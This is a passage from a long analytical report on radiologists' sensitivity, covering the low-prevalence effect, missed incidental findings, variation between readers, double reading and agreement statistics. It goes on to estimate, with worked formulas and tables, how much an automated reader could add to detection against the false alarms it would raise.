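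The two explanations predict different kinds of miss by radiologists. Eye-tracking researchers divide misses into three types. In search errors, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In recognition errors, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In decision errors, the reader looks at it for longer but still doesn't report it. The three are traditionally thought to be about equally common, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Quitting the search early should mainly add search errors, while a stricter criterion for reporting an abnormality should mainly add decision errors. AI software that points to suspicious spots might therefore help more with search errors than with decision errors.

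Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect of rarity on radiologists. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "no" when the experimenter told viewers after every picture whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of this feedback confirms that "no" was correct, which teaches people to keep saying no. Radiologists rarely get such feedback. In one experiment Caruso and colleagues describe, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, and rarity made both groups less willing to say yes, but only when they received feedback. They also found signs of publication bias, because smaller studies reported larger effects. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, which is typical of breast screening.

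### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test session

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancers had been found at screening. Others were visible to Birdwell in retrospect on mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal one or two years before the diagnosis. The women in the normal group had remained free of cancer for at least two years.

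The researchers gave the 100 cases invented names and slipped them into the screening work of a large Boston hospital over nine months. Each case went to one of the fourteen radiologists who had agreed to take part. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that any of them was a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

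| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.37 | 1.79 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. In ordinary work the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found seven of these 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The signs were therefore visible to a radiologist who was looking for them.

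Judging by the percentages, a stricter criterion is not enough to explain the result. In the test session, the readers found 88% of the cancers and flagged 27% of the normal mammograms. On a standard bell curve these shares correspond to 1.175 and −0.613, and the difference between them, 1.788, is d′, the measure of skill. If the radiologists' skill had stayed the same in ordinary work and only their criterion had become stricter, so that they flagged 20% of the normal mammograms, the second value would be −0.842. Adding 1.788 gives 0.946, which corresponds to finding 83% of the cancers. They would have missed 17%, not 30%. To miss 30% through a stricter criterion alone, they would have had to flag only about 10% of the normal mammograms.

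A stricter criterion therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 18 percentage points between the two conditions. This calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If suspicion varied more among cancers than among normal mammograms, the predicted miss rate would be slightly lower, so a stricter criterion still wouldn't explain the rest of the difference.

Chance may explain the rest. Each case had only one reading in ordinary work, so the 20% and 30% come from 10 normal mammograms and 15 cancers. The difference in d′ is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.3 if all readings are treated as independent. A difference that size could easily arise even if d′ had not changed. Alternatively, the radiologists may really have detected less in the clinic because they searched less thoroughly.

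The test session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that researchers were watching and that their decisions would not affect any patient, and they had no clinic to run. Evans and colleagues acknowledge these differences but say they were unavoidable, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening mammograms showed cancer, and nobody could read enough normal mammograms in a laboratory to bring the prevalence near 1%. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. That seems right, but the argument doesn't address interruptions, time pressure or the knowledge that an extra false alarm has no consequences in a test.

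Wolfe suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that perhaps half of the misses in screening could be due to low prevalence, and notes that the 30% miss rate in the clinic is within the usual estimates for screening. But the estimate of half assumes that prevalence explains the whole difference between the clinic and the test session. Evans and colleagues also chose the cancers, including some that another radiologist had already missed, so the similarity to the usual miss rate may be a coincidence. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists miss cancers at work that they could find in a test, but weaker evidence that rarity alone is the reason.

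### Experiments that found little or no effect

In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 21%, and the readers' accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, stayed the same.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) changed only how many abnormal images radiologists expected to see. Twenty-two experienced radiologists looked for lung lesions on the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and 15 of the X-rays were abnormal. The researchers told one group that 9 X-rays were abnormal before one reading and that 15 were before the other. They told another group 15 and 22. When the radiologists expected more abnormal X-rays, they looked at each image for longer and at more points on it, but their ROC results did not change significantly.

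*Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with CT colonography, in which a computer turns a CT scan into a view from inside the bowel. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched ten 30-second videos of such views, five of which contained a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. They clicked the mouse when they saw one. Each trainee saw the same ten videos three times, believing that the videos came from groups of patients in which 20%, 50% or 80% had an abnormality.

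The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they expected a prevalence of 20%, 86% when they expected 50%, and 75% when they expected 80%. Fanshawe and colleagues say the increase from 20% to 50% may have been due to chance, because detection did not keep rising at 80% and the increase came mainly from two of the five polyps. The videos also played at a fixed speed, so the trainees could not stop searching early, and any part of the effect caused by stopping early would not have appeared.

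These results do not necessarily conflict with the Boston experiment. The area under the ROC curve does not measure how cautious a reader is, so a reader can have the same area in two settings and still miss more cancers in one of them. Gur and colleagues re-analysed their data and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a change in criterion.

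The studies also covered different ranges of prevalence. Gur and colleagues went no lower than 2%, and Reed and colleagues told their readers to expect between 30% and 73% abnormal images, far above the prevalence in screening. Telling people the prevalence may also affect them less than months of reading normal scans. Fanshawe and colleagues cite Lau and Huang, who argued that people respond to the targets they have seen, not to what they are told to expect.

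Taken at face value, the Boston figures show a fall in d′ as well as a stricter criterion, whereas Gur and colleagues and most laboratory studies found no fall in d′. A better test of whether d′ falls would have the same radiologists score inserted cases from 1 to 100 in ordinary screening, and score similar cases in a clinic for women with suspicious findings, where cancer is much more common. Evans and colleagues proposed inserting cases at that later stage. The scores would give a full ROC curve for each setting. If the curves matched, rarity would be changing only the threshold. A lower screening curve would mean that readers were also losing information, perhaps by searching less.

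Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to expect that radiologists require stronger evidence before calling a scan abnormal when abnormalities are very rare. A radiologist's miss rate on a case set enriched with abnormal scans may therefore not match the rate in practice. It remains unclear whether radiologists also become worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones.

### Findings nobody asked about

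People can also miss an obvious object because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, about half of the viewers counting passes in a ball game did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. When Drew, Vo and Wolfe later put a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, only four reported the gorilla.

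Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung scan. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) instead used a finding that matters to patients. Fifty radiologists, half of them trainees, were asked to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm on seven chest CTs. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices and was about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules they were asked to mark.

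Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) did not report the mass, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. Those who missed the mass had about as many years of experience as those who saw it, and found about as many lung nodules. Chest specialists did no better than the others. The share who overlooked the mass may be a little higher than 66%, because the researchers asked directly about breast cancer at the end. Three of the 17 radiologists who then said yes had also answered that the scan seemed no different from the others or that they had noticed no other medical finding.

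Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible abnormalities to tick. Only one (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes, so the mass was easy to see for radiologists who were thinking about it. But the list included "a breast mass", which gave the second group a direct hint as well as a broader task. The first group also had a narrower task than radiologists have at work, where they are expected to report anything important. Radiologists would usually also view a chest scan with soft-tissue display settings, which show a breast mass more clearly than the lung settings used in the experiment.

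So 66% is not an estimate of how often radiologists miss breast masses on chest CTs. The experiment does show that a radiologist's experience and skill at the main task may be poor predictors of whether they will notice something unexpected. This also fits the earlier evidence on incidental blood clots in the lung.

Finding one abnormality can also make a reader less likely to report another on the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" because they once assumed that readers stopped looking after finding the first abnormality. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, early stopping explains only some of these misses. Finding one target can also direct attention towards similar things. The final scan in the breast mass experiment had 11 lung nodules, all small, round and very different from the mass.

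### Performance during a long reading session

If radiologists adjust to what they see, their performance should change as they read more normal scans. Sian Taylor-Phillips and Markus Elze of Warwick University looked for this change in six earlier reader studies. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that radiologists spent 9–23% less time per case as the session went on in the four studies that recorded time. In the three studies with the longest sessions, of 60 to 100 cases, sensitivity fell or specificity rose. Taylor-Phillips and Elze did not see this in the shorter sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, and sensitivity rose in one set of 27.

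Falling sensitivity suggests tiredness or fading attention, while rising specificity suggests a stricter criterion. Both problems might be worse in screening, where radiologists may read hundreds of mammograms between cancers. However, these readers worked on enriched case sets, and readers who expect few abnormalities may need time to adjust when they see many. Taylor-Phillips and Elze wanted researchers to check the pattern in clinical reading before anyone acted on it.

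### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most attempts to weaken the prevalence effect in the laboratory have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect, and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Experiments disagree on whether double reading reduces the effect, so the extra cancers that a second radiologist finds may have little to do with prevalence.

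Of the seven remedies that Wolfe and his colleagues tested, only a burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the practice mainly made people more willing to report a target.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students search pictures for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of the pictures. They added 50 extra pictures with feedback, either together in the middle of the task or scattered through it. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, the students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra pictures.

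That second result is discouraging for very unusual diagnoses. Inserting known cancers into a radiologist's work might help with cancers that look similar, but a hospital could hardly insert examples of everything a radiologist might see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also tested inserted targets and found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Researchers have also tried misleading feedback, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) tested along with motivation. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report an abnormality. A hospital could not easily justify deceiving its radiologists in this way, which would also lead to extra recalls of real patients.

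Checklists are meant to help with unexpected findings. In *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, Lavender and Greer (2024) gave the scans from the breast mass experiment to 32 radiologists, mostly trainees, at cancer centres in Guangzhou, China. After each scan, 18 answered a short checklist that asked whether they had followed their usual search pattern, checked their blind spots and were satisfied with their search. Almost 80% missed the breast mass, whether or not they used the checklist. The study had a quarter of the participants it needed, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a general reminder seems to help much less than a list that names the abnormality, and a list of every possible abnormality would take too long to use.

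Inserted cases may be more useful for measurement than for training. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could check their radiologists by adding known cases to their normal work, as many countries already check baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. With fifty inserted cancers per radiologist, a hospital could measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 11 percentage points, without waiting years for enough cancers to turn up. The researchers found it laborious to create the false records and keep them out of the official reports, but software could do much of that work.

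## How much do radiologists differ from one another?

An average sensitivity includes results from radiologists who find almost every cancer and from others who miss a third or more. The best data on these differences come from breast screening, because registries can link thousands of cancers to the people who read the mammograms.

*How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* quotes older registry figures for American screening, and Onega and colleagues give newer American figures for tomosynthesis. *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 million mammograms from Stockholm and looked closely at 24 radiologists who each read more than 5,000 a year. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed eight Dutch radiologists through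 106,093 examinations. The medical news site MDedge describes a study of 123 American radiologists and 35,895 diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when a woman already has a lump or another sign of cancer.

| Readers | Sensitivity | Recalls or false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| American screening, older data (10th percentile, median, 90th percentile) | 67.5%, 81.3%, 89.3% | 5.1%, 10.6%, 17.3% of healthy women recalled |
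| American screening with tomosynthesis (25th percentile, median, 75th percentile) | 83.3%, 89.2%, 92.9% | 6.4%, 8.1%, 10.3% of all women recalled |
| Stockholm, 24 high-volume readers (averages of the lowest and highest quarters) | 63%, 84% | 2%, 5% of healthy women flagged |
| Netherlands, 8 readers (lowest, highest) | 51.5%, 75.0% | 0.9%, 1.5% of all women referred |
| American diagnostic mammograms, 123 readers (lowest, median, highest) | 27%, 79%, 100% | 0%, 4.3%, 16% of healthy women flagged |

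Each column runs from low to high separately, so the radiologist with the lowest sensitivity isn't necessarily the one with the fewest false alarms. The last row is probably the least reliable, because the 123 radiologists read an average of fewer than 300 diagnostic mammograms each. A radiologist who saw only a few cancers could easily score 27% or 100% by luck.

The Stockholm readers differed most on basal cancers, a less common and often aggressive type. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the least sensitive quarter of readers found 53% of basal cancers and the most sensitive quarter found 89%, compared with 67% and 85% for invasive cancers. The basal figures come from fewer cases, so the true gap may be smaller, but a radiologist's overall sensitivity is clearly a poor guide to how well they detect each type.

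### Ten cancers a year

Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year and 5 in every 1,000 show cancer, so she sees 10 cancers. If she finds 8, her measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so she could be among the best readers in the country or among the worst.

More years of data improve the estimate of a radiologist's sensitivity only slowly. A hospital would need about 137 cancers to have an 80% chance of showing that her true sensitivity is 70% rather than 80%. Collecting that many from her work would take nearly 14 years, or 140 years for a finding ten times rarer.

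Recall rates are much easier to measure than cancer detection rates, because radiologists recall women far more often than they find cancers. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) calculated how many mammograms a typical American radiologist must read before an auditor can be 95% confident that she is not among the worst 10%. The answer was 120 for recall and 2,770 for the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. American radiologists read 1,777 mammograms a year on average.

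Burnside and colleagues then checked four radiologists at their own hospital over three years. Of the 12 yearly cancer detection rates, only 5 were high enough to pass with confidence. Two of the radiologists each had a year below 2.5 cancers per 1,000, the minimum that experts consider acceptable. Over the three years combined, all four passed. An auditor who looked at single years might have sent two adequate radiologists for retraining. However, a rate that combines several years may not reflect how well the radiologist reads now.

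### Separating chance from real differences

Duijm and colleagues found that if the eight Dutch radiologists were equally skilled, they would differ this much by luck only about 3 times in 1,000 (P = 0.003). So at least some of the differences were real, but the test doesn't show how large the real differences were.

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation is due to chance by comparing the observed variance with the variance that chance alone would produce. Onega and colleagues' tomosynthesis figures cover 3,018 cancers, so the 73 radiologists in their sensitivity analysis saw at most 41 each on average. If all 73 had the same true sensitivity of 87.4%, their measured sensitivities would still have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was about 7, judging by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Variance is the square of the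 standard deviation, so chance accounts for at least about half of the variance (roughly 25 out of 50). The American radiologists probably differ much less in true sensitivity than in the table.

Chance explains less of the difference between radiologists in Stockholm. The 24 high-volume readers there saw about 160 cancers each, so chance alone would give the share they detected a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If they had all been equally good, the lowest and highest quarters of readers would have detected an average of about 69% and 77% of cancers. They actually detected 63% and 84%, so chance explains only about a fifth of the variance. The rest includes differences in skill and caution, and perhaps also differences between the women screened, since some radiologists may have read for clinics with older patients, whose mammograms are easier to interpret.

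The study of 123 radiologists dealt with both problems by using a hierarchical model, which adjusts for differences between patients and pulls each radiologist's result towards the group average. The pull is stronger for radiologists who saw fewer cancers. With the Stockholm average and spread, a reader who found 5 of 10 cancers would get an estimate of about 68%, because chance often produces a low result when there are only ten cancers. A reader who found 50 of 100 would get about 56%.

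### What explains the real differences

In the study of 123 radiologists, those at academic medical centres found 88% of cancers and the others found 76%. The academic radiologists also raised more false alarms (7.8% against 4.2%), but their overall accuracy seemed somewhat better. Radiologists who spent at least a fifth of their time on breast imaging found 80% of cancers, compared with 70% for those who spent less. Radiologists who had trained recently or had performed more biopsies tended to have a lower threshold for flagging a mammogram, so they found more cancers but flagged more healthy women. The number of mammograms read in the previous year made no difference.

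Evidence is mixed on whether radiologists who read more cases are more accurate. In *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, 905 radiologists and breast physicians read test sets. Those who normally read fewer than 20 cases a week found 75.5% of the cancers, and those who read more than 200 found 85.5%. But sensitivities within the low-volume group had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so many of its members found a larger share of cancers than the average high-volume reader. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 200 mammograms to 28 readers. Volume did not predict accuracy among the 21 who read mammograms routinely, though the seven who did not read them routinely had lower specificity.

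Reading too many mammograms may also be a problem. A Norwegian study covered 2.4 million examinations and 121 radiologists, according to Health Imaging. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* reports that radiologists performed best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 a year, and that sensitivity declined above that. It mentions tiredness and time pressure as possible reasons for the decline. None of these studies assigned radiologists to read more or fewer scans, so part of the benefit of volume may be that people who are good at reading mammograms choose to read more of them.

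Among the Dutch radiologists, who all read more than 6,500 exams a year, years of experience explained almost none of the differences in sensitivity. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of women each radiologist referred, which would account for just over half of the variance. Part of that correlation arises because more than a third of the women referred had cancer, so a radiologist who found more cancers automatically referred more women. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the radiologists had different thresholds for referral.

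### How often two readers agree

Researchers also compare readers by giving them the same scans and counting how often they agree, which works even when nobody knows the truth about each scan. The usual score is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two readers would reach by guessing:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each flag 10 of 1,000 scans, and 5 of those scans are the same, they agree on 990 scans, or 99%. If each had flagged 10 scans at random, they would both flag a given scan with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 and both pass it with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, so they would agree on 98.02% of scans on average. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49.

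Some researchers prefer a version called PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, which is simply twice the observed agreement minus 1.

| Scans each reader flags, out of 1,000 | Scans both flag | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.96 |

In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on 401,682 English mammograms, each read independently by two people. For women who had been screened before, the readers agreed on 97.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.62. Among women who had cancer or were diagnosed by the next screening, agreement was lower (90.2%) but kappa was higher (0.80). Among the other women, agreement was 97.4% and kappa was only about 0.5. Quinn and colleagues conclude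 that kappa is unsuitable for screening and that researchers should use percentage agreement, PABAK or a similar score instead.

Kappa can't be compared between groups with very different prevalence, but the recommended alternatives, such as PABAK, have a worse problem when findings are rare. In the last row of the table, the readers never flag the same scan, so the score should be close to zero, and kappa is. PABAK is still 0.96, which researchers would usually call almost perfect agreement.

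A simpler measure of agreement is the share of flagged scans that both readers flagged. In the English data for women who had been screened before, at least one reader flagged 16,208 women, and both flagged 7,488 of them (46%). Readers agreed more often about women who had cancer. Of the women flagged by at least one reader, both flagged 82% of those with cancer and 38% of those without.

Published rates of agreement between readers vary a lot. Quinn and colleagues cite Irish screening, where readers agreed on 98.6% of digital mammograms, and a Korean study of 1,000 mammograms with 12 cancers, where readers agreed on 88.7% and kappa was 0.27. The Korean readers used a seven-point scale that the researchers later reduced to recall or no recall, which may have lowered their agreement.

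### What a second reader adds

The pattern in the English data suggests that a second reader should find a few more cancers and raise many new false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what happened with 99,013 Dutch digital mammograms:

| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 530 |
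| False alarms per cancer found | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%, and had to read about 1,200 mammograms for each extra cancer. That is a lot of work, but the second reader produced 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer, which is fewer per cancer than most American radiologists produce across all their recalls.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* covers 805,206 women at 33 centres in England. The second reader alone found 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 9%, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. These cancers were smaller, had spread to fewer lymph nodes, and were more often ductal carcinoma in situ (30.5% against 22%), in which the abnormal cells have not left the milk ducts. Finding such cancers early may be the purpose of screening, but some would never have harmed the woman and others could safely have been found at her next mammogram.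 The second reader therefore probably improves health by less than 9%.

The gain from double reading also depends on who the second reader is. In the older Dutch study, double reading with a discussion of disagreements found 37 more cancers than single reading, and the two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of them. The discussions spared 25 women a referral but caused one cancer to be missed. Double reading narrowed the range of sensitivities from 51.5–75.0% to 62.0–77.0%.

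Duijm and colleagues also had pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, read every mammogram. One radiologist and two radiographers would have found 75.2% of cancers if the programme had referred everyone they flagged, compared with the 68.6% that two radiologists found. But the team with radiographers would have referred 1.96% of women instead of 1.36%, so part of its advantage came from a lower threshold for referral.

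Programmes could choose pairs of radiologists that work well together. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. In England, pairs of two readers with high detection rates flagged more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and pairs of two with low rates flagged fewer than 7.6. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the researchers sorted readers using the same data. None of the six pairing rules they tried did significantly better overall than random pairing, because every strong pair left weaker readers to be paired with each other. Pairing strong readers with weak ones could still be fairer, because a woman's chance of having her cancer found would depend less on who read her mammogram.

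### Four human standards

In Stockholm, the average first reader found 73% of cancers, while the most sensitive quarter of high-volume readers found 84%, or perhaps 82% after allowing for chance. An AI system that found 77%, counted the same way, would be more sensitive than the average first reader but less sensitive than that quarter.

The system would probably also detect fewer cancers than a pair of readers. Gommers and colleagues found that Swedish pairs flagged 3.4 cancers per 1,000 women, about 10% more than the 3.1 flagged by single readers. Raising the average reader's sensitivity by the same proportion gives roughly 80% for a pair, before the two readers discuss any disagreements. The pairs also flagged about a third more women than single readers did, so the system might still perform better overall if it raised far fewer false alarms.

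The fourth standard is the radiologist who would read the scan. In Stockholm that could be someone from the least sensitive quarter, who found 63%, and the system would then be a large improvement. For a rare finding on a night shift, it may be a general radiologist who has seen two or three cases in their career. That is too few to measure the person's sensitivity directly, so a hospital would have to estimate it from many radiologists with similar training and workloads.

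## How does radiologists' sensitivity limit what an automated reader can add?

An extra reader can add only the abnormalities missed by the radiologist used as the standard. The number missed depends on how many scans there are, how common the abnormality is and how sensitive the radiologist is.

### The basic formula

Suppose radiologists read N scans, a share p of the scans contain the abnormality, and the radiologists report a share S of those. Of the N × p abnormal scans, they find N × p × S and miss the rest:

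Maximum added detection = N × p × (1 − S)

A perfect extra reader, which caught every abnormality and never raised a false alarm, would add exactly this many detections. Here is the limit for three invented findings:

| Per 100,000 scans | 6 in 1,000 scans abnormal, sensitivity 75% | 1 in 10,000 abnormal, sensitivity 60% | 1 in 100 abnormal, sensitivity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 600 | 10 | 1,000 |
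| Radiologists find | 450 | 6 | 980 |
| Maximum added detection | 150 | 4 | 20 |
| Largest possible relative gain | 33% | 67% | 2% |
| Scans read per added detection | 667 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

An automated reader can increase detections by at most (1 − S) / S, where S is radiologists' sensitivity. Prevalence cancels out of this ratio, so it doesn't show how many patients would benefit. For the rarest of these findings, a company could truthfully advertise up to 67% more detections when its software would find at most four more patients per 100,000 scans. Finding those four may still be worthwhile if the condition is a treatable emergency.

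Published results also look different in relative and absolute terms. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports that software found 29 additional brain bleeds on 4,946 head CTs, an increase of 12.2%, or one more bleed for every 171 scans. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers, or one more per 1,000 women.

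### Misses that were out of reach

The formula also counts missed abnormalities that were not visible on the scan. Multiplying by v, the share of misses that were visible, removes them. For interval cancers, v is usually the 20–25% given earlier, but it varies. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* gives 12.9% for a British group of patients. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found 31.1% among 119 Swiss interval cancers in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. For tomosynthesis, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that reviewers judged that radiologists had clearly missed 17% of 46 interval cancers and that another 22% had shown significant signs.

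Subelack and colleagues argue that software can also detect some cancers that reviewers can't see, which would make v larger. Their AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 11 of the 82 cancers (13.4%) where the reviewers saw nothing abnormal. But it gives scores that high to the same share of women without breast cancer, so these scores are not evidence that it detected the cancers.

Evidence that the software marked the right place is more convincing than a high score alone. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest score. On 37 of them, the system had marked the correct spot although the reviewers saw no sign of cancer there even in hindsight. Some of these marks may have been right by chance. A mammogram usually shows each breast from two angles, and the system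 marked the right place in both views on only 21% of the cancers with no signs or unspecific ones, compared with 48% of the more visible cancers. In the tomosynthesis study, the software located 16 of the 46 cancers but marked the wrong place on 11 others. Software can probably detect a few cancers that reviewers call invisible, but a high score on a mammogram from a woman who later had cancer does not prove that the software found the cancer.

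Earlier detection also doesn't always help the patient, so a further factor, b, is the share of visible misses in which it would have changed the outcome. Houssami and Hunter include a Welsh study in which 81.6% of women were alive ten years after screening had found their cancer, compared with 55% of women whose interval cancer a reader had missed. If earlier detection had given the second group the same survival as the first, about 27 more in every 100 would have been alive after ten years. That is probably too optimistic, because survival counted from an earlier diagnosis looks longer even if treatment achieves nothing, and screening tends to find slow-growing cancers. However, survival figures leave out the benefit to women who would have lived either way but could have had milder treatment.

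With both factors included, the limit is N × p × (1 − S) × v × b. For the finding present in 6 of 1,000 scans, about 38 of the 150 misses would be visible if v is 25%, and detecting them would change survival for about 10 women. That number would be 5 if v is 13% and 16 if v is 39%.

### How many false alarms is a detection worth?

A real extra reader also flags healthy people, and a hospital needs some way to weigh this harm against the added detections. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), the starting point is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would order further tests. Suppose a doctor would do ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer, but no more. Her threshold probability is 10%, and she accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer. In general, a threshold probability t implies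 (1 − t) / t false alarms per detection, so an extra reader breaks even when

Added false alarms = added detections × (1 − t) / t

The same condition can be stated more simply. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that using a model to choose whom to treat is better than treating nobody only if the share of flagged patients who have the disease exceeds t. For an extra reader, this share must exceed t among the patients whom only that reader flags.

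The overall positive predictive value can hide a much lower value among the additional patients recalled. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. Consensus meetings reviewed every mammogram that a radiologist found suspicious or that received the highest AI score. Adding the AI system raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. The positive predictive value of a recall fell only from 15.2% to 13.7%, but just 10 of the 149 additional women recalled (6.7%) had cancer, so there were about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer. This trade is acceptable at a threshold of 5% but not at 10%. The consensus meetings also had to review 861 more mammograms, or 86 per extra cancer.

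Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. One found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, but wrongly flagged more healthy people. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected, with medians of 4,250 among patients and 1,250 among professionals. Boone and colleagues also cite a study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer.

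The bowel figures are hard to take literally. Participants accepted 2,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Each false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that this perforates the bowel in 1 of 500 people, so they were accepting four or five perforations per extra cancer. For polyps, they accepted only 6 false alarms per detection. They gave up 45 percentage points of specificity for a ten-point gain in sensitivity for cancer, and 15 points for the same gain for polyps. Because polyps were 125 times as common as cancers in the example, this threefold difference in specificity given up became a 375-fold difference in false alarms per detection. The participants may have been reacting mainly to the ten-point gain, although the researchers also showed them the absolute numbers.

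Applied to the three invented findings, different exchange rates give very different limits on false alarms, even for an extra reader that finds every miss:

| Per 100,000 scans | 6 in 1,000 abnormal | 1 in 10,000 abnormal | 1 in 100 abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum added detection | 150 | 4 | 20 |
| False alarms allowed at 9 per detection | 1,350 (1.4% of normal scans) | 36 (0.04%) | 180 (0.2%) |
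| False alarms allowed at 500 per detection | 75,000 (75%) | 2,000 (2%) | 10,000 (10%) |

Current software has a false-positive rate far above 0.04%. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of breast screening, reports that one system wrongly flagged 11% of examinations at the strictest threshold in the analysis. If software for the rarest finding wrongly flagged the same share, it would flag about 300 times as many normal scans as the nine-to-one rate allows. A radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of these flags without further tests, and might dismiss some true findings too.

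Vickers and colleagues point out that doctors who set a threshold probability have normally already considered how much early treatment helps, so multiplying the detections by b as well would count that benefit twice. They also suggest a way to include the cost of running the test itself. If a hospital would run a perfect reader on at most 5,000 scans to find one case, each scan subtracts 1/5,000 of a detection. Reading 100,000 scans then subtracts 20 detections, which would cancel the entire benefit for the finding that radiologists already catch 98% of the time. For the rarest finding, the loss would be five times the benefit.

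### When both miss the same abnormality

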